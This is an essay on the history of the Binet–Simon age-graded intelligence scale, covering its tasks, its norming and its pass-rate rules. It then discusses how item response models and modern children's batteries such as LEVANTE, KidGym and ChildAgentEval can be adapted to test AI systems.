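# Age-Graded Mental Scales as a Model for Testing AI Systems

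## What Binet and Simon built, and why it was a scale

The Binet–Simon scale is a series of short tasks for estimating how far a child's intelligence has developed. The French psychologist Alfred Binet (1857–1911) and the physician Théodore Simon published it in Paris in 1905, and revisions followed in 1908 and 1911. The tasks range from very easy to hard, and an examiner gives them in person, one at a time. In the two later versions, each task is assigned to roughly the age at which most children can do it, so the examiner can report that a child performs like a typical seven-year-old, whatever the child's actual age. The scale became the model for later intelligence tests. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now want an ordered set of tasks on which any subject can be placed, and the scale is a worked example of one, with published figures.

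### The commission and the certificates

An 1882 law made schooling compulsory in France from age six to thirteen, and by 1904 teachers were complaining publicly about pupils who could not follow the lessons. In October 1904 the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission to study what to do for these pupils. The commission decided on the type of special school, the conditions of admission, the staff and the teaching methods. It also required a pedagogical and medical examination before any child was moved from an ordinary school to a special class. The examiners had to certify that the child's intelligence kept him from benefiting, to an average degree, from ordinary teaching.

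The commission did not say how to conduct that examination. It named no questions or tests and gave no way of comparing the child with normal children. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, an English translation of their papers from 1905 to 1911, Binet and Simon (1916) attributed these omissions to the commission's purpose, which was administrative rather than scientific. They offered their tests to provide the missing method.

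Before the scale, a child's diagnosis rested on a doctor's impression. Physicians sorted patients into three grades, from lowest to highest "idiot", "imbecile" and *débile*. (The American editor of the translation rendered the last as "moron", a word he coined. All of these were diagnostic terms of the time.) A Dr Blin, of the Vaucluse asylum, noticed that children arrived there with several contradictory certificates, which might call the same child an imbecile, an idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. Binet and Simon went through the diagnoses of patients leaving the Bicêtre hospital and found only two feeble-minded patients in four years, although the admissions bureau had sent in more than thirty. The others' diagnoses had changed while they were in the hospital.

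Binet and Simon thought an agreed vocabulary would help only a little. The doctors in Blin's examples already used the same terms and still disagreed about the same child, because each drew the boundaries where he liked. The fault lay mainly in the examination, which gave doctors no fixed signs to look for, so nobody could tell whether treatment worked. A child might spend six years in a hospital, improve, and leave with a worse label because a different doctor wrote the second certificate. Even one doctor's standards could drift over the years, and if he ran the institution, he might unintentionally rate patients lower on entry and higher on exit.

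Blin had tried his own remedy, a list of set questions with marks for each topic. Binet and Simon approved of fixing the questions in advance but disliked that the result was only a total. A score of 70 was nearer normal than a score of 36, but the total did not show what a child with 36 marks could do or how far he was behind others of his age. Blin had also graded the questions by his own estimate of their difficulty, and children of seven or eight got full marks on series he had meant for children of ten and over. A better instrument would need to tie its results to something people already understood and base its order of difficulty on trials.

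### Three versions

The 1905 version consists of thirty tests in order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match before the subject's eyes and watches whether they follow it. In the last, he asks for the difference between esteem and affection, and between weariness and sadness. Binet and Simon had tried all the tests at the Salpêtrière hospital and in Paris primary schools, and had discarded many others. They compared colleagues who devised tests from theory alone to a man colonizing Algeria on a map, in his dressing gown. A session lasted twenty minutes at most, with about two minutes for each test. The subject had nothing to read or write, because Binet and Simon wanted to test judgment independently of schooling. They also considered memory less important than judgment. They were then observing a girl whose memory was much greater than their own, but whom they classed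 as an imbecile.

This first list didn't assign ages to the tests. In other papers that year, Binet and Simon compared particular children with what was normal for an age. For example, a twelve-year-old called Martin was scarcely at the level of a seven-year-old on most points of judgment. But the tests themselves were only roughly ordered by difficulty. Tests seven to nine, on naming and recognizing objects, turned out to be about equally hard. Binet and Simon kept all three because the tests marked an important border between two diagnoses, and they wanted that border to be firmly established.

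In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped the tests by age, from three to thirteen, placing each test at the age when most of the schoolchildren they examined passed it. The groups varied in size, with eight tests at age seven and three at age thirteen.

The 1911 revision evened out the number of tests to five a year. Binet dropped tests that depended on what a child had learned at home, such as his own age or the days of the week, or at school, such as taking dictation. The tests for eleven and twelve had proved too hard, so he moved them up to twelve and fifteen respectively. He also added an adult level, which took most of its tests from the old thirteen-year group. *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon, 1915), a short manual, contains the complete list. It has levels for every year from three to ten, then twelve, fifteen and adult. The four-year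 level still has only four tests.

Six tasks from the 1911 list give an idea of the range.

| Level | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Point to nose, eyes and mouth | The child shows each one when asked |
| Five years | Say which of two boxes of the same size is heavier | The child picks 12 grams over 3, and 15 over 6 |
| Eight years | Repeat five digits | One exact repetition in three attempts |
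| Ten years | Say what is silly in each of five sentences | Three good answers |
| Twelve years | Say as many words as possible in three minutes | At least sixty words |
| Adult | Give three differences between a king and the president of a republic | Birth against election, life against a fixed term, wide powers against limited ones |

One of the silly sentences is "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and myself." Another is about a cyclist who has broken his head and died instantly, and who, it is feared, may not recover. In an earlier, less successful version of the task, Binet and Simon asked absurd questions with a straight face to see whether the child would play along. Some very intelligent children did, out of shyness or respect, but a whole class of backward children at the Salpêtrière laughed aloud at every one of the same questions when they were dictated. Because a child might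 play along out of deference as well as poor judgment, Binet and Simon began to warn the child that something silly was coming.

A single task could also test children at several age levels. A three-year-old shown a picture of people in a predicament lists what is there, such as a man and a cart. A seven-year-old describes what the people are doing. Older children interpret the picture, saying for example that the family is moving out because it has not paid the rent. Binet and Simon placed interpretation at age twelve in 1908 and at age fifteen in 1911.

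### A place on a scale instead of a verdict

The commission's question was whether a child should stay or move. A single test of suitable difficulty, with a pass mark, would have answered it. Because of the uses they had in mind, Binet and Simon instead built a much longer series, which starts at the lowest level an examiner can observe.

One reason for using a scale was that the border of the normal varied with a person's circumstances. Binet and Simon called an adult normal if he could run his own life and earn his keep in the station he was born to, and they accepted that a peasant who is normal in the fields may fall short in the city. An examiner who used a pass mark fixed for one setting would misjudge people in the other, but with a scale he can move the line without changing anyone's position. He must still define the line. Some physicians had published percentages of "slightly" and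 "profoundly" feeble-minded pupils without saying where slight ended. Binet and Simon likened this to announcing that 43 per cent of the men in Paris are tall and 42 per cent short, without defining either word.

A scale can also measure change. Suppose a boy enters a hospital at the level of a two-year-old and leaves some years later at the level of a five-year-old. He would fail a pass-fail test for ordinary schooling both times, but a scale would show his gain and let us ask how much of it exceeds what growth alone would have brought. The contradictory certificates had made that comparison impossible.

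Binet and Simon also expected others to use the same series of tests for other purposes, such as courts weighing a defendant's responsibility and the army examining recruits. In schools, they used it to distinguish backwardness in schoolwork from backwardness in intelligence. When eleven-year-old Germaine moved to Levallois-Perret, a headmistress turned her away, officially because the school was full. Germaine read haltingly and was three years behind in her schoolwork, but she was scarcely a year behind on the scale, and Binet and Simon concluded that her intelligence was normal.

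A scale takes more work to build than a threshold, which needs tasks of only one difficulty. It needs tasks at every level, each tried on enough children to show where it belongs, and most of them will be far too easy or far too hard to be worth giving to any one child. The advantage is that anyone who has a scale can set one or more thresholds on it afterwards, whereas passes and failures at a single level aren't enough to reconstruct a scale.

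Binet and Simon wrote in 1905 that their scale does not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because one cannot lay intellectual qualities side by side as one can lengths. It ranks them, and they thought the ranking was as good as a measure for practical purposes. This slightly overstated its value. The ranking can show that one child stands above another, or level with the average child of eight, but it is less safe to treat the step from six to seven as equal to the step from nine to ten. By 1911 Binet was nonetheless averaging levels across a school class, which treats those steps as equal, and reporting that its pupils were 1.7 years ahead.

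The 1908 scale ended at age thirteen. A pupil who passed all the tests for that age might well have been above that level, but the tests could not measure by how much.

### Neither a single test nor a weighing machine

Binet and Simon looked for a single test at which a child stopped, which would have let them ignore the rest, but they did not find one. Ten nine-year-olds took the five tests for their age and had 44 successes and 6 failures. On the tests for age ten, the same children had 36 successes and 14 failures. No test stopped all of them, and different children failed different tests. One child passed test A and failed test B, and another of the same age did the reverse.

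Binet and Simon gave two reasons why a child's results may be uneven across tests. The tests draw on different faculties, which develop unequally, so a child with a good memory does well at repeating digits and a child with a trained hand does well at ordering weights. Attention also varies, and any child may fail an easy test in a moment of boredom. Binet and Simon therefore called it "chimerical and absurd" to judge a child's intelligence on any single test, and they relied only on the total.

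In 1911 Binet went further, writing that "one test signifies nothing" but five or six signify something, and that it hardly matters which tests they are so long as there are many. His evidence came by accident from a colleague, Mlle Giroud, who had given schoolchildren a list of some forty questions that an Italian doctor had written for patients. She judged that barely eight or ten suited children, yet the number of good answers rose quite regularly with age. The result is striking, but it depends on the fact that children get better at nearly everything as they grow, so even poor questions, added together, give a total that rises with age.

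Binet and Simon did not always follow the rule. They said that if they could keep only one test, they would keep the pictures, and they trusted their comprehension questions to settle doubtful cases at once. One boy of ten and a half looked half asleep, read syllable by syllable and could not name the day of the week. When asked why we should judge people by their acts and not their words, he replied that words are not very sure and acts are surer. They let that answer settle his case. The story shows how misleading a few failures can be, and how readily an experienced examiner will let one good answer outweigh them.

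Binet and Simon also warned that their method needed a trained examiner. They wrote in 1908 that it was not like the weighing machine in a railway station, which prints a ticket for whoever stands on it, and that a busy doctor who left it to hospital attendants would be disappointed. They wanted a beginner to practise on about twenty children, over five or six sessions of two hours. The examiner had to keep to the exact wording, give no help, and mark each answer with a plus for success, a minus for failure, or an exclamation mark for absurdity. A child who hears 2, 8, 7, 3, 9 and recites numbers in their natural order fails differently from one who forgets a digit, and Binet and Simon took the first error as a sign of weak judgment rather than weak memory.

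Binet and Simon's reliance on impressions is in some tension with their complaint that doctors did the same. They acknowledged this, and answered that their examination follows a fixed plan, takes the child's exact age into account and compares the answers with a real average. This is a fair but partial answer. Two examiners who ask the same questions can at least compare their judgments of the same replies, which Blin's colleagues could not, but they may still judge those replies differently.

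### Terms, and the same choice for AI systems

Several terms are useful for describing tests of any subject, human or not. An *item* is a single task or question, and a *battery* is a collection of different tests that an examiner gives and reports together. An *age-graded scale* is a set of tasks in order of difficulty, each tied to the age at which children typically pass it. The *norm group* is the group of people whose results determine each item's difficulty, and an item's *pass rate* is the share of that group that passes it. A subject's *mental age* is the age at which typical performance matches the subject's result. Binet called this "intellectual level" or "mental level".

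The *basal level* is the age level at which the subject passes every item, and the examiner counts credit from there. The *ceiling* is the point above which the scale can no longer distinguish between subjects. The *scatter* is the spread of a subject's passes and failures across the levels between the two. A *skill profile* keeps the results for each kind of ability separate, before anyone totals them. A *cut-off* is a chosen point on the scale at which some decision changes. The last two terms are newer than Binet. An *item response model* is a formula that gives the chance of a pass from the subject's ability and the item's difficulty. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

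People who test AI systems have to choose between a threshold and a scale for much the same reasons as the commission's examiners did. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know only whether it can do some dangerous thing, and can build one hard test with a pass mark. A failure answers that question for the time being, but it doesn't show whether the model fell just short or far short, or whether it improved on its predecessor. If the safeguards or the intended users change, the old pass mark may no longer fit the decision. With graded tasks, the developer could place each new model on a scale, track changes between models, and set or reset the cut-off separately. But the tasks' order of difficulty must hold for the subject being tested. Binet could take his order from the schoolchildren of Paris because he meant to place mostly children like them.

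## Choosing tasks and assigning each to an age

To build an age-graded scale, researchers try many tasks on children, record the pass rate at each age, assign each task to a level, and check the levels on more children. Binet and Simon did all of this between 1905 and 1911. They published enough figures for readers to see how much of the scale came from the children's results and how much from their own judgment.

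### Trying tasks on children

A task belongs on such a scale only if children pass it more often as they get older. Binet and Simon first tried a jigsaw puzzle made from a card cut into ten pieces, but dropped it because success depended too much on luck. A child who happened to join the first two or three pieces correctly could guess the rest, while a very intelligent child might fail, and success was sometimes unrelated to age. A card cut into two triangles worked better. Only a third of four-year-olds could put the rectangle back together, but hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed.

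Binet and Simon could not have guessed the tasks' order of difficulty. They wrote that they would never have believed that children take from age four to age seven to progress from repeating three digits to repeating five. Memory for sentences also improved less with age than they had expected. The longest sentences that a group of six-year-olds could repeat had 18 to 24 syllables, while a group aged nine and ten managed 16 to 22. Sentence length therefore separates these ages poorly, although they still kept a 26-syllable sentence as a test for age twelve.

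A small change to a task could shift its assigned age by years. For the 1911 revision, Binet showed children three pairs of lines in which the right-hand line was longer, and then three more pairs to see whether they would keep choosing the right-hand line out of habit. In one version, the left-hand line was 5 millimetres longer in the later pairs, and every child from seven to ten noticed. In another, the later lines were equal, and only one of ten eight-year-olds and five of thirteen ten-year-olds avoided the error. Binet kept the version with equal lines and assigned it to age twelve.

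### What "the majority" meant

In 1908, Binet and Simon wrote that they had arranged the tests by the ages at which "the majority of children succeed in them". They reported many of the pass rates as rough fractions, so we can check the placements. The table shows where six of the tests would fall if each were placed at the first age at which at least half, or at least three-quarters, of the children pass.

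| Test | Share of children passing | Level in 1908 | 50% rule | 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy comprehension questions | Half at 7 and 8, three-quarters at 9, all at 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Definitions that go beyond an object's use | Half at 7 and 8, all at 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Giving change from twenty sous | Few at 7, a third at 8, all at 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Three words in two sentences | Almost none at 8, a third at 9, half at 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
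| Abstract definitions | A third at 10, nearly all at 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Absurd sentences | Almost none at 9, a quarter at 10, half at 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 or later |

The easy comprehension questions are about what to do after missing a train, being hit accidentally by a playmate, or breaking something that belongs to someone else. In the three-word test, the child writes one or two sentences containing "Paris", "fortune" and "stream". Binet and Simon gave no pass rate for this test at eleven, but every eleven-year-old could do the harder task of fitting the words into a single sentence, so a 75 per cent rule places the easier version at eleven. Both tests were at the ten-year level in 1908, but a 50 per cent rule places them three years apart and a 75 per cent rule places them two years apart.

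Binet and Simon set no percentage in their 1908 paper for assigning a test to an age, though later accounts often credit Binet with a 75 per cent rule. They also did not closely follow their own wording, "the majority". If that means more than half, the easy comprehension questions would belong at nine and the three words at eleven. Half of the ten-year-olds passed the harder comprehension questions, which Binet and Simon called "transitional between ten and eleven years" but listed under ten.

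In 1911 Binet published tables of pass rates and used them to justify his new order, again without naming a threshold. He moved the easy comprehension questions to age nine, as a 75 per cent rule would require, but left the test of using three words in two sentences at age ten, as a 50 per cent rule would. Among eight-year-olds, 80 or 90 per cent passed each of four tests on his new eight-year level, but only 50 per cent passed the fifth, repeating five digits. Only 40 per cent of seven-year-olds passed each of two tests that he placed at seven. The pass rates he accepted ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, so he was not following a 75 per cent rule.

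There was a good reason to want more than half of the children of a given age to pass each test assigned to that age. In 1908 a child reached a level by passing all of its tests, or all but one. If a level has five tests, and an average child of that age has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each, the child will pass at least four only 19 per cent of the time. Most average children will then come out below their real age. The chance of reaching the level rises to 63 per cent if the pass rate on each test is 75 per cent, and to 92 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Real results are not independent, since a child who passes one test is more likely to pass the next, but the right pass rate still depends on how passes are turned into a level. It is better to check that average children come out at their own age than to rely on any fixed percentage.

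### The check on 203 children

Binet and Simon expected about as many children in a large group to test ahead of their age as behind it, though not every child would test at his age. Twice as many behind as ahead would mean that the tests were too hard. Neighbouring ages should also give clearly different results. Binet and Simon examined 203 pupils aged three to twelve in the primary and nursery schools of Paris. Each pupil was close to a birthday and was examined for at least half an hour.

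| Result on the scale | Children |
|---|---|
| Two years ahead | 2 |
| One year ahead | 42 |
| At age | 103 |
| One year behind | 44 |
| Two years behind | 12 |

Half of the children tested at the level for their age, 44 were ahead and 56 were behind. Binet and Simon noted that many of those behind were three- and four-year-olds, who often refused to answer. The scale's weak point was that it hardly distinguished nine-year-olds from ten-year-olds. About as many ten-year-olds as nine-year-olds tested at the nine-year level, and about as many nine-year-olds as ten-year-olds tested at the ten-year level. Binet and Simon did not know whether the tests were at fault. In a separate check on 70 children, they found none who failed one level but passed a higher one.

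The result is moderately good evidence that the levels suited these children. It would be stronger if the 203 children had not been used to assign the tests to ages, because levels tend to fit the children whose pass rates were used to set them. Binet and Simon do not mention this limitation in their account of the check.

The 1908 sample had a more serious problem, which Binet disclosed in 1911. He and Simon had asked school directors to send only pupils who were regular in their studies, because they were in a hurry to learn about average children. No child in their table scored more than two years above or below his age, and they concluded that intelligence varies less between children than height does. The selection may have produced much of that uniformity. For the 1911 revision, two school directors, Levistre and Morlé, tested about a hundred pupils regardless of their progress at school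 and found some who were three or more years ahead or behind on the scale.

The selection may also have affected the ages assigned to the tests. In the later group, 21 pupils were behind in their studies and 12 were ahead, so accepting only regular pupils would exclude more weak pupils than strong ones. Pass rates would then be somewhat too high, and tests would be assigned to ages somewhat too young. The effect was probably small.

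The children's social background mattered more than the choice between 50 and 75 per cent. Binet and Simon had stressed in 1908 that all their subjects came from the "so-called working class". In 1911 another director, whose school lay in the richest quarter of Paris, tested seven or eight pupils and found some who were four and even five years ahead. The sample was tiny, and one examiner's habits could explain part of the gap, but four years is still a larger difference than the choice of percentage could produce. Binet also described his own norm group inconsistently. He placed Levistre's and Morlé's schools in "the poor quarters of Paris", but a few pages later he gave their pupils an average social standing.

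### Revising the levels

Binet's social evidence bears on the tests he removed in 1911 for depending on what someone had taught the child. Besides those already mentioned, he dropped counting one's fingers, copying a written sentence and recalling facts from a passage one has read. He left schoolwork to a separate set of tests by his colleague Vaney. A single adult can change the age at which a child passes such items. Reciting the days of the week was a test for age nine, yet Binet and Simon had met many six-year-olds in a nursery school who could do it because a parent or teacher had thought to teach them. They had put the names of the months and of the colours in the same category, but Binet kept both tests and moved each down a year. He did not explain why these were safer than the days of the week.

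He regarded his final table of pass rates as a norm. If other examiners got different results, he wrote, the reason must be their incapacity or social conditions. He did not mention the possibility that some tasks were assigned to the wrong ages, for which the American psychologist Lewis Terman reported evidence in December 1911.

Terman (1911), in *The Binet-Simon Scale for Measuring Intelligence*, described trials on about four hundred children aged four to thirteen near Stanford University in California. The original scale was far too easy for the younger children and too hard for the older ones. Nine years of real age corresponded to only five years of test age. An unusually rich or poor sample cannot easily explain this, because it would shift scores in the same direction at every age. To correct the scale, many of the easy tests would have to move to younger ages and some of the hard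 ones to older ages.

| Test | Paris, 1908 | Paris, 1911 | California, 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two boxes is heavier | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Choose the prettier face | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Name four colours | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Repeat five digits | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Give change | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Absurd sentences | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Terman also split up the easy comprehension questions. He placed the one about missing a train at age six, and the ones about being hit by a playmate and breaking an object at age nine. Binet and Simon had scored the three together, requiring two good answers, so their single pass rate hid the three-year difference between them. Terman thought their data very limited and "rather carelessly elaborated", but he ended up convinced that such scales were feasible, which he had not fully expected.

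Other users found the same distortion. Kuhlmann (1922), in *A Handbook of Mental Tests*, presented a revision based on seven years of testing in Minnesota. It corrected the scale's tendency to measure too high at the lower end and too low at the upper. He dropped nineteen of the original tests, including the easy comprehension questions, and kept thirty-seven in a scale of 129 tests. The norms came from more than 2,000 normal children, and he gave most of the school-age tests to between 100 and 500 of them. He found his youngest subjects at "baby contests" at county and state fairs, where the entrants were brighter than average. He allowed for this instead of making the tests harder until the contestants scored at their real ages.

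Kuhlmann then compared average mental age with real age at each year. The eight-year-olds averaged 8.13 and the ten-year-olds 10.16, and from twelve to fifteen the averages matched real age to two decimal places. The fit is so close that he had probably adjusted the levels using the same children. Binet had left the irregularities in his own table, and remarked that a curve of "too regular beauty" is often a sign of tampering. Adjusting levels to fit is legitimate, but only testing new children can show whether the fit holds beyond the original group.

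### The Rasch model

Another weakness of Binet's tables, which every long scale shares, is that not every child took every test. To save effort, Binet gave eight-year-olds the tests for eight, nine and ten, and went back to easier ones only after a child failed. Forty-two eight-year-olds tried to name the colours, and 38 succeeded. Only ten tried to repeat five digits, which was then a test for age seven, and five succeeded. These ten were mostly the weaker children, so their 50 per cent pass rate was too low for the whole group. Binet assumed that the other 32 would have passed, which gives 37 out of 42, or 88 per cent. He conceded that this was somewhat arbitrary. The estimate was probably also too high, since only half of Levistre's and Morlé's eight-year-olds could repeat five digits.

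An item response model does the same job with less guesswork. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each child an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, δ, on one common scale. The chance that the child passes the item is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. A child with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 1, and a 27 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 2. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers together. It can therefore compare two children who took different items, provided that enough items link them.

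Binet and Simon's 1908 pass rates can illustrate the Rasch model if we treat all children of one age as equally able. At nine, three-quarters passed the easy comprehension questions, so the odds of passing were 3 to 1. A third could put three given words into two sentences, so the odds were 1 to 2. The odds on the comprehension questions were six times as high, and in the Rasch model that ratio is the same for every child. At ten, half passed the three-word task, so the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 on the comprehension questions, a pass rate of 86 per cent. Binet and Simon reported that all ten-year-olds passed. At eight, half passed the comprehension questions, so the model predicts a pass rate of 14 per cent on the three-word task, but Binet and Simon reported that almost none passed.

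The real pass rates rose more steeply than the predicted ones, but the groups were small, so this may be chance. If the true rate is 86 per cent, all ten children in a group will pass about one time in five. The model also assumes that items keep the same order of difficulty, and the same differences in difficulty, for everyone who takes them.

When difficulties and abilities are on one scale, testers can choose the pass rate last. Under a 50 per cent rule, an item belongs at the age whose typical ability equals its difficulty. Under a 75 per cent rule, it belongs at the age whose typical ability is 1.1 above its difficulty, because that difference gives 3 to 1 odds of passing.

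Guessing complicates this, because a child who knows nothing still has a 25 per cent chance on a question with four options. Modern versions of the formula include this minimum, which raises the chance of success when ability equals difficulty from 50 to 62.5 per cent. With two options that chance is 75 per cent, and a 50 per cent rule would place the item at an age when children were only guessing. Binet and Simon met this problem with their two boxes, so they showed a second pair and then the first pair again to rule out luck.

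### Norming a modern children's battery

The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE) is an international project that offers researchers open tasks for measuring children's development and pools the results. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* (Kachergis and colleagues) describes nine short tasks for ages five to twelve, which cover mathematics, language, reasoning, executive function (the control of one's attention and impulses) and social cognition. Children answer on a tablet or computer by choosing among a few options. Researchers first gave the tasks to 1,034 children in Colombia, Germany and Canada.

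The project looked for existing tasks before writing new ones. According to LEVANTE's *Measure selection*, it gave priority to measures that already had norms across the ages of interest, needed little translation and were free to use. LEVANTE's *Pilot psychometric goals* lists the team's standards for keeping a measure after the pilot. Raw scores had to correlate with age at above 0.3, with no sign that the youngest children failed everything or the oldest passed everything. Scores from a second session, between a week and a month later, had to correlate with those from the first at above 0.60. The researchers also planned to look for items on which children of equal ability had unequal chances of passing because of their sex or culture. The ten-piece jigsaw would have failed the age requirement. Binet's procedure has no counterpart to the check for sex and culture.

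*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with children on six of the tasks, explains how the tasks were then calibrated. After an initial period of collecting norms, the tasks became adaptive. The computer picks each item to suit the child's estimated ability, so that young children don't fail repeatedly and older ones don't get bored. Most tasks use the Rasch model with a floor for guessing. Mental rotation uses a version that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate weaker from stronger children. Kachergis and colleagues put the time for the whole battery at about an hour.

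Because children now see different items, the plain percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of growth, as it was in Binet's first table. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes a correction for this in LEVANTE's 159-item vocabulary test. The researchers used each child's ability score to calculate how many of the items a child of that ability would be expected to get right, then averaged the results by age. Binet made the same correction, but he assumed that untested children would all have passed or all have failed, whereas the researchers used a fitted formula.

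The norm group is large but uneven. Tan and colleagues used data from 1,020 children in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The Colombian children took the tasks at school, the German children at home and the Canadian children in a laboratory. LEVANTE puts all of them on a common scale of ability, but warns that differences between the sites cannot be interpreted, because the countries also differed in how researchers recruited and tested the children. LEVANTE's *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation* gives data users the same warning. An average across the three sites therefore does not describe the typical child in any particular place.

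Applying norms to other children takes further work. For a new language, LEVANTE requires specialists to review the items and tests to confirm that the items behave as they do in existing versions. The sentence understanding task also requires enough new data to run an adaptive test. Even within one task, it is an open question whether a calibration holds for other children. *Applying the Levante IRT Model to Spark Datasets* sets out to test this with two outside groups of children, using a task on attention and impulse control.

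### The choices for an AI battery

Anyone building an age-graded battery for AI systems faces the same decisions, because the ages have to come from children, and the builder must first specify which children. A model that matches typical eight-year-olds in a working-class district of Paris might, with the same answers, match much younger children in a rich district. A sample from ordinary schools that includes children who are ahead or behind is the most natural choice if "eight years old" is to mean what readers expect.

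The country matters for similar reasons, and because of language. If the model will take the items in English, the pass rates should come from children who took them in English. This leaves much less data. For the vocabulary test, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* had 145 English-speaking children, or about eighteen for each year of age from five to twelve if they were evenly spread. Levistre and Morlé had about twenty.

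Samples that small give imprecise pass rates. Suppose that exactly half of all nine-year-olds would pass an item. In about 95 per cent of random samples of twenty children, the observed pass rate would fall between about 28 and 72 per cent. With a hundred children the range narrows to between 40 and 60 per cent, and with four hundred to between 45 and 55. An item response model can estimate an item's difficulty more precisely from the same children because it uses answers from every age, but its estimate of typical ability at nine still depends mostly on the nine-year-olds. A hundred children at each year of age seems a reasonable minimum for a battery that reports ages to the nearest year.

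The required pass rate is the easiest of these decisions to overlook and the easiest to change after testing. Binet's easy comprehension questions are a test for age seven under a 50 per cent rule, age nine under a 75 per cent rule and age ten in the 1908 list. A developer whose model answers them could choose the age that makes the result look impressive or reassuringly modest. The builder should therefore fix the percentage before testing any model, and publish each item's pass rate at every age so that others can apply a different percentage.

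## Giving children's tests to an AI system

The age assigned to a task is valid only if examiners give the task the same way as when the pass rates were measured, so Binet and Simon set rules for the examination as well as the questions. The examiner sits with the child in a quiet room while a secretary records the answers word for word. He begins with the tests for the child's own age, because harder ones discourage children and easier ones make them wonder whether the examiner is making fun of them. He keeps to the set wording even if he fears that the child has not understood, since understanding the question is part of the test. He encourages the child constantly and looks pleased with every answer, right or wrong, but his words ("Go on!", "Marvelous!") must give the child no information.

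A computer program can easily send every AI model the same words, but separating encouragement from help is harder. An instruction to reason step by step contains nothing about the item, so it resembles encouragement, while a worked example is help. Both can change scores a great deal. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from KidGym, a set of game-like tasks modelled on a children's test. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to reason step by step, its success at placing objects in the right baskets rose from 46 to 95 per cent. Worked examples often made results worse. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given one, its success at picking out an object it had just seen fell from 97 to 47 per cent, perhaps because it copied the example instead of using the new scene. Testers should therefore fix such instructions and examples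 in advance and publish them with the scores.

Binet and Simon also used a separate mark, a zero, for silence. They knew of a four-year-old who would not speak to his school's director for two years, until she left him alone with a cat. Models sometimes refuse to answer a question, or answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. These replies also need their own mark, because a tester who counts them as failures confuses unwillingness or bad formatting with inability.

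### A subject with no age

An AI model has no age to determine where a test should begin, so Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned one in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*. Their test, ChildAgentEval, released in May 2026, has ten subtests modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which compares a child with others of the same age. They gave each AI agent (a model that can operate software, here a web browser) a nominal age of 7, 10, 13 or 16 and started each subtest at the item for that age. If the agent fails the first two items, the program goes back to easier ones. It ends the subtest after a set number of zero scores in a row.

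These rules save a child's time by assuming that anyone who passes an item would pass the easier ones, and that anyone who fails several would fail the harder ones. Neither assumption is safe for a model. In one KidGym task, a diamond is hidden in one of several chests in a maze. When Ye and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to reason step by step, it succeeded 47 per cent of the time at the easiest level and 71 per cent at the hardest. A stop rule might have ended the test before o3 reached the level where it did best. Since a model does not get tired or bored, testers can give it every item, starting from the lowest level.

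Age also affects the score. Binet's mental age depends only on which items the subject passes, but a Wechsler score also depends on the subject's real age. Wechsler scores average 100 at every age, with a standard deviation of 15. In Shen and colleagues' results, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got full marks on both memory subtests at all four nominal ages. Its memory score was 180 when scored as a seven-year-old and 167 when scored as a sixteen-year-old.

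### Tasks that need a body, eyes or a voice

Many of Binet's items cannot be given as text. At the five-year level, the child compares two weights, copies a square, counts four coins, fits two triangles together and repeats a sentence. A text-only examination could include only the sentence. At the fifteen-year level, it could include every test but the picture, four of the five. Dropping the physical items therefore removes most of the lower end of the scale, where the examiner looks for a basal level. Two of the easiest remaining questions, on the child's family name and sex, have no right answer for a model.

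Researchers can instead describe the scene in words. *Comparing Machines and Children*, a 2023 study of Google's text-based model LaMDA, did this with experiments from developmental psychology. In one, which tests whether children understand that hidden objects still exist, the researchers told LaMDA about a car driving behind a curtain and asked whether the car still existed. A child has to pick out the car and follow its movement, but the description gives the model this information. The age at which children pass the original test therefore doesn't show how hard the written version is.

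KidGym, which Ye and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, rebuilds the tasks as a computer game. It started from the Wechsler scale for preschool children, some of whose subtests ask a child to touch parts of the body, handle blocks or draw symbols. In KidGym, the model sees a picture of a small grid and chooses from a lettered list of actions, such as picking up the object with a certain label. The program then carries out the action and shows the new scene. KidGym tests execution, memory, learning, planning and reasoning from pictures. Six of its twelve tasks test one of these abilities and six test two together, each at three levels of difficulty.

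The Wechsler scale also rewards speed, but a model's speed depends largely on its size and the hardware it runs on. Ye and colleagues instead measured accuracy within a limited number of steps. Binet's test of saying sixty words in three minutes also depends on speed, and a model can print sixty words almost at once.

The table gives success rates at the easiest level for the best of the 2025 models they tested, without step-by-step instructions or examples.

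| Task | Best model | Random choice | Young adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put objects in the right baskets | 100% | 24% | 98% |
| Complete a picture of an animal | 83% | 25% | 100% |
| Complete an abstract pattern | 30% | 25% | 100% |
| Collect an exact number of objects | 72% | 15% | 100% |
| Find the hidden diamond | 66% | 5% | 97% |

The models completed pictures of animals far more often than patterns with no name, although the two tasks have the same rules. Their counting errors were partly due to difficulty seeing the images. When Ye and colleagues enlarged each grid square from 64 to 96 pixels across, o3's success rate at the easiest counting level rose from 30 to 59 per cent. People had counted perfectly at the smaller size.

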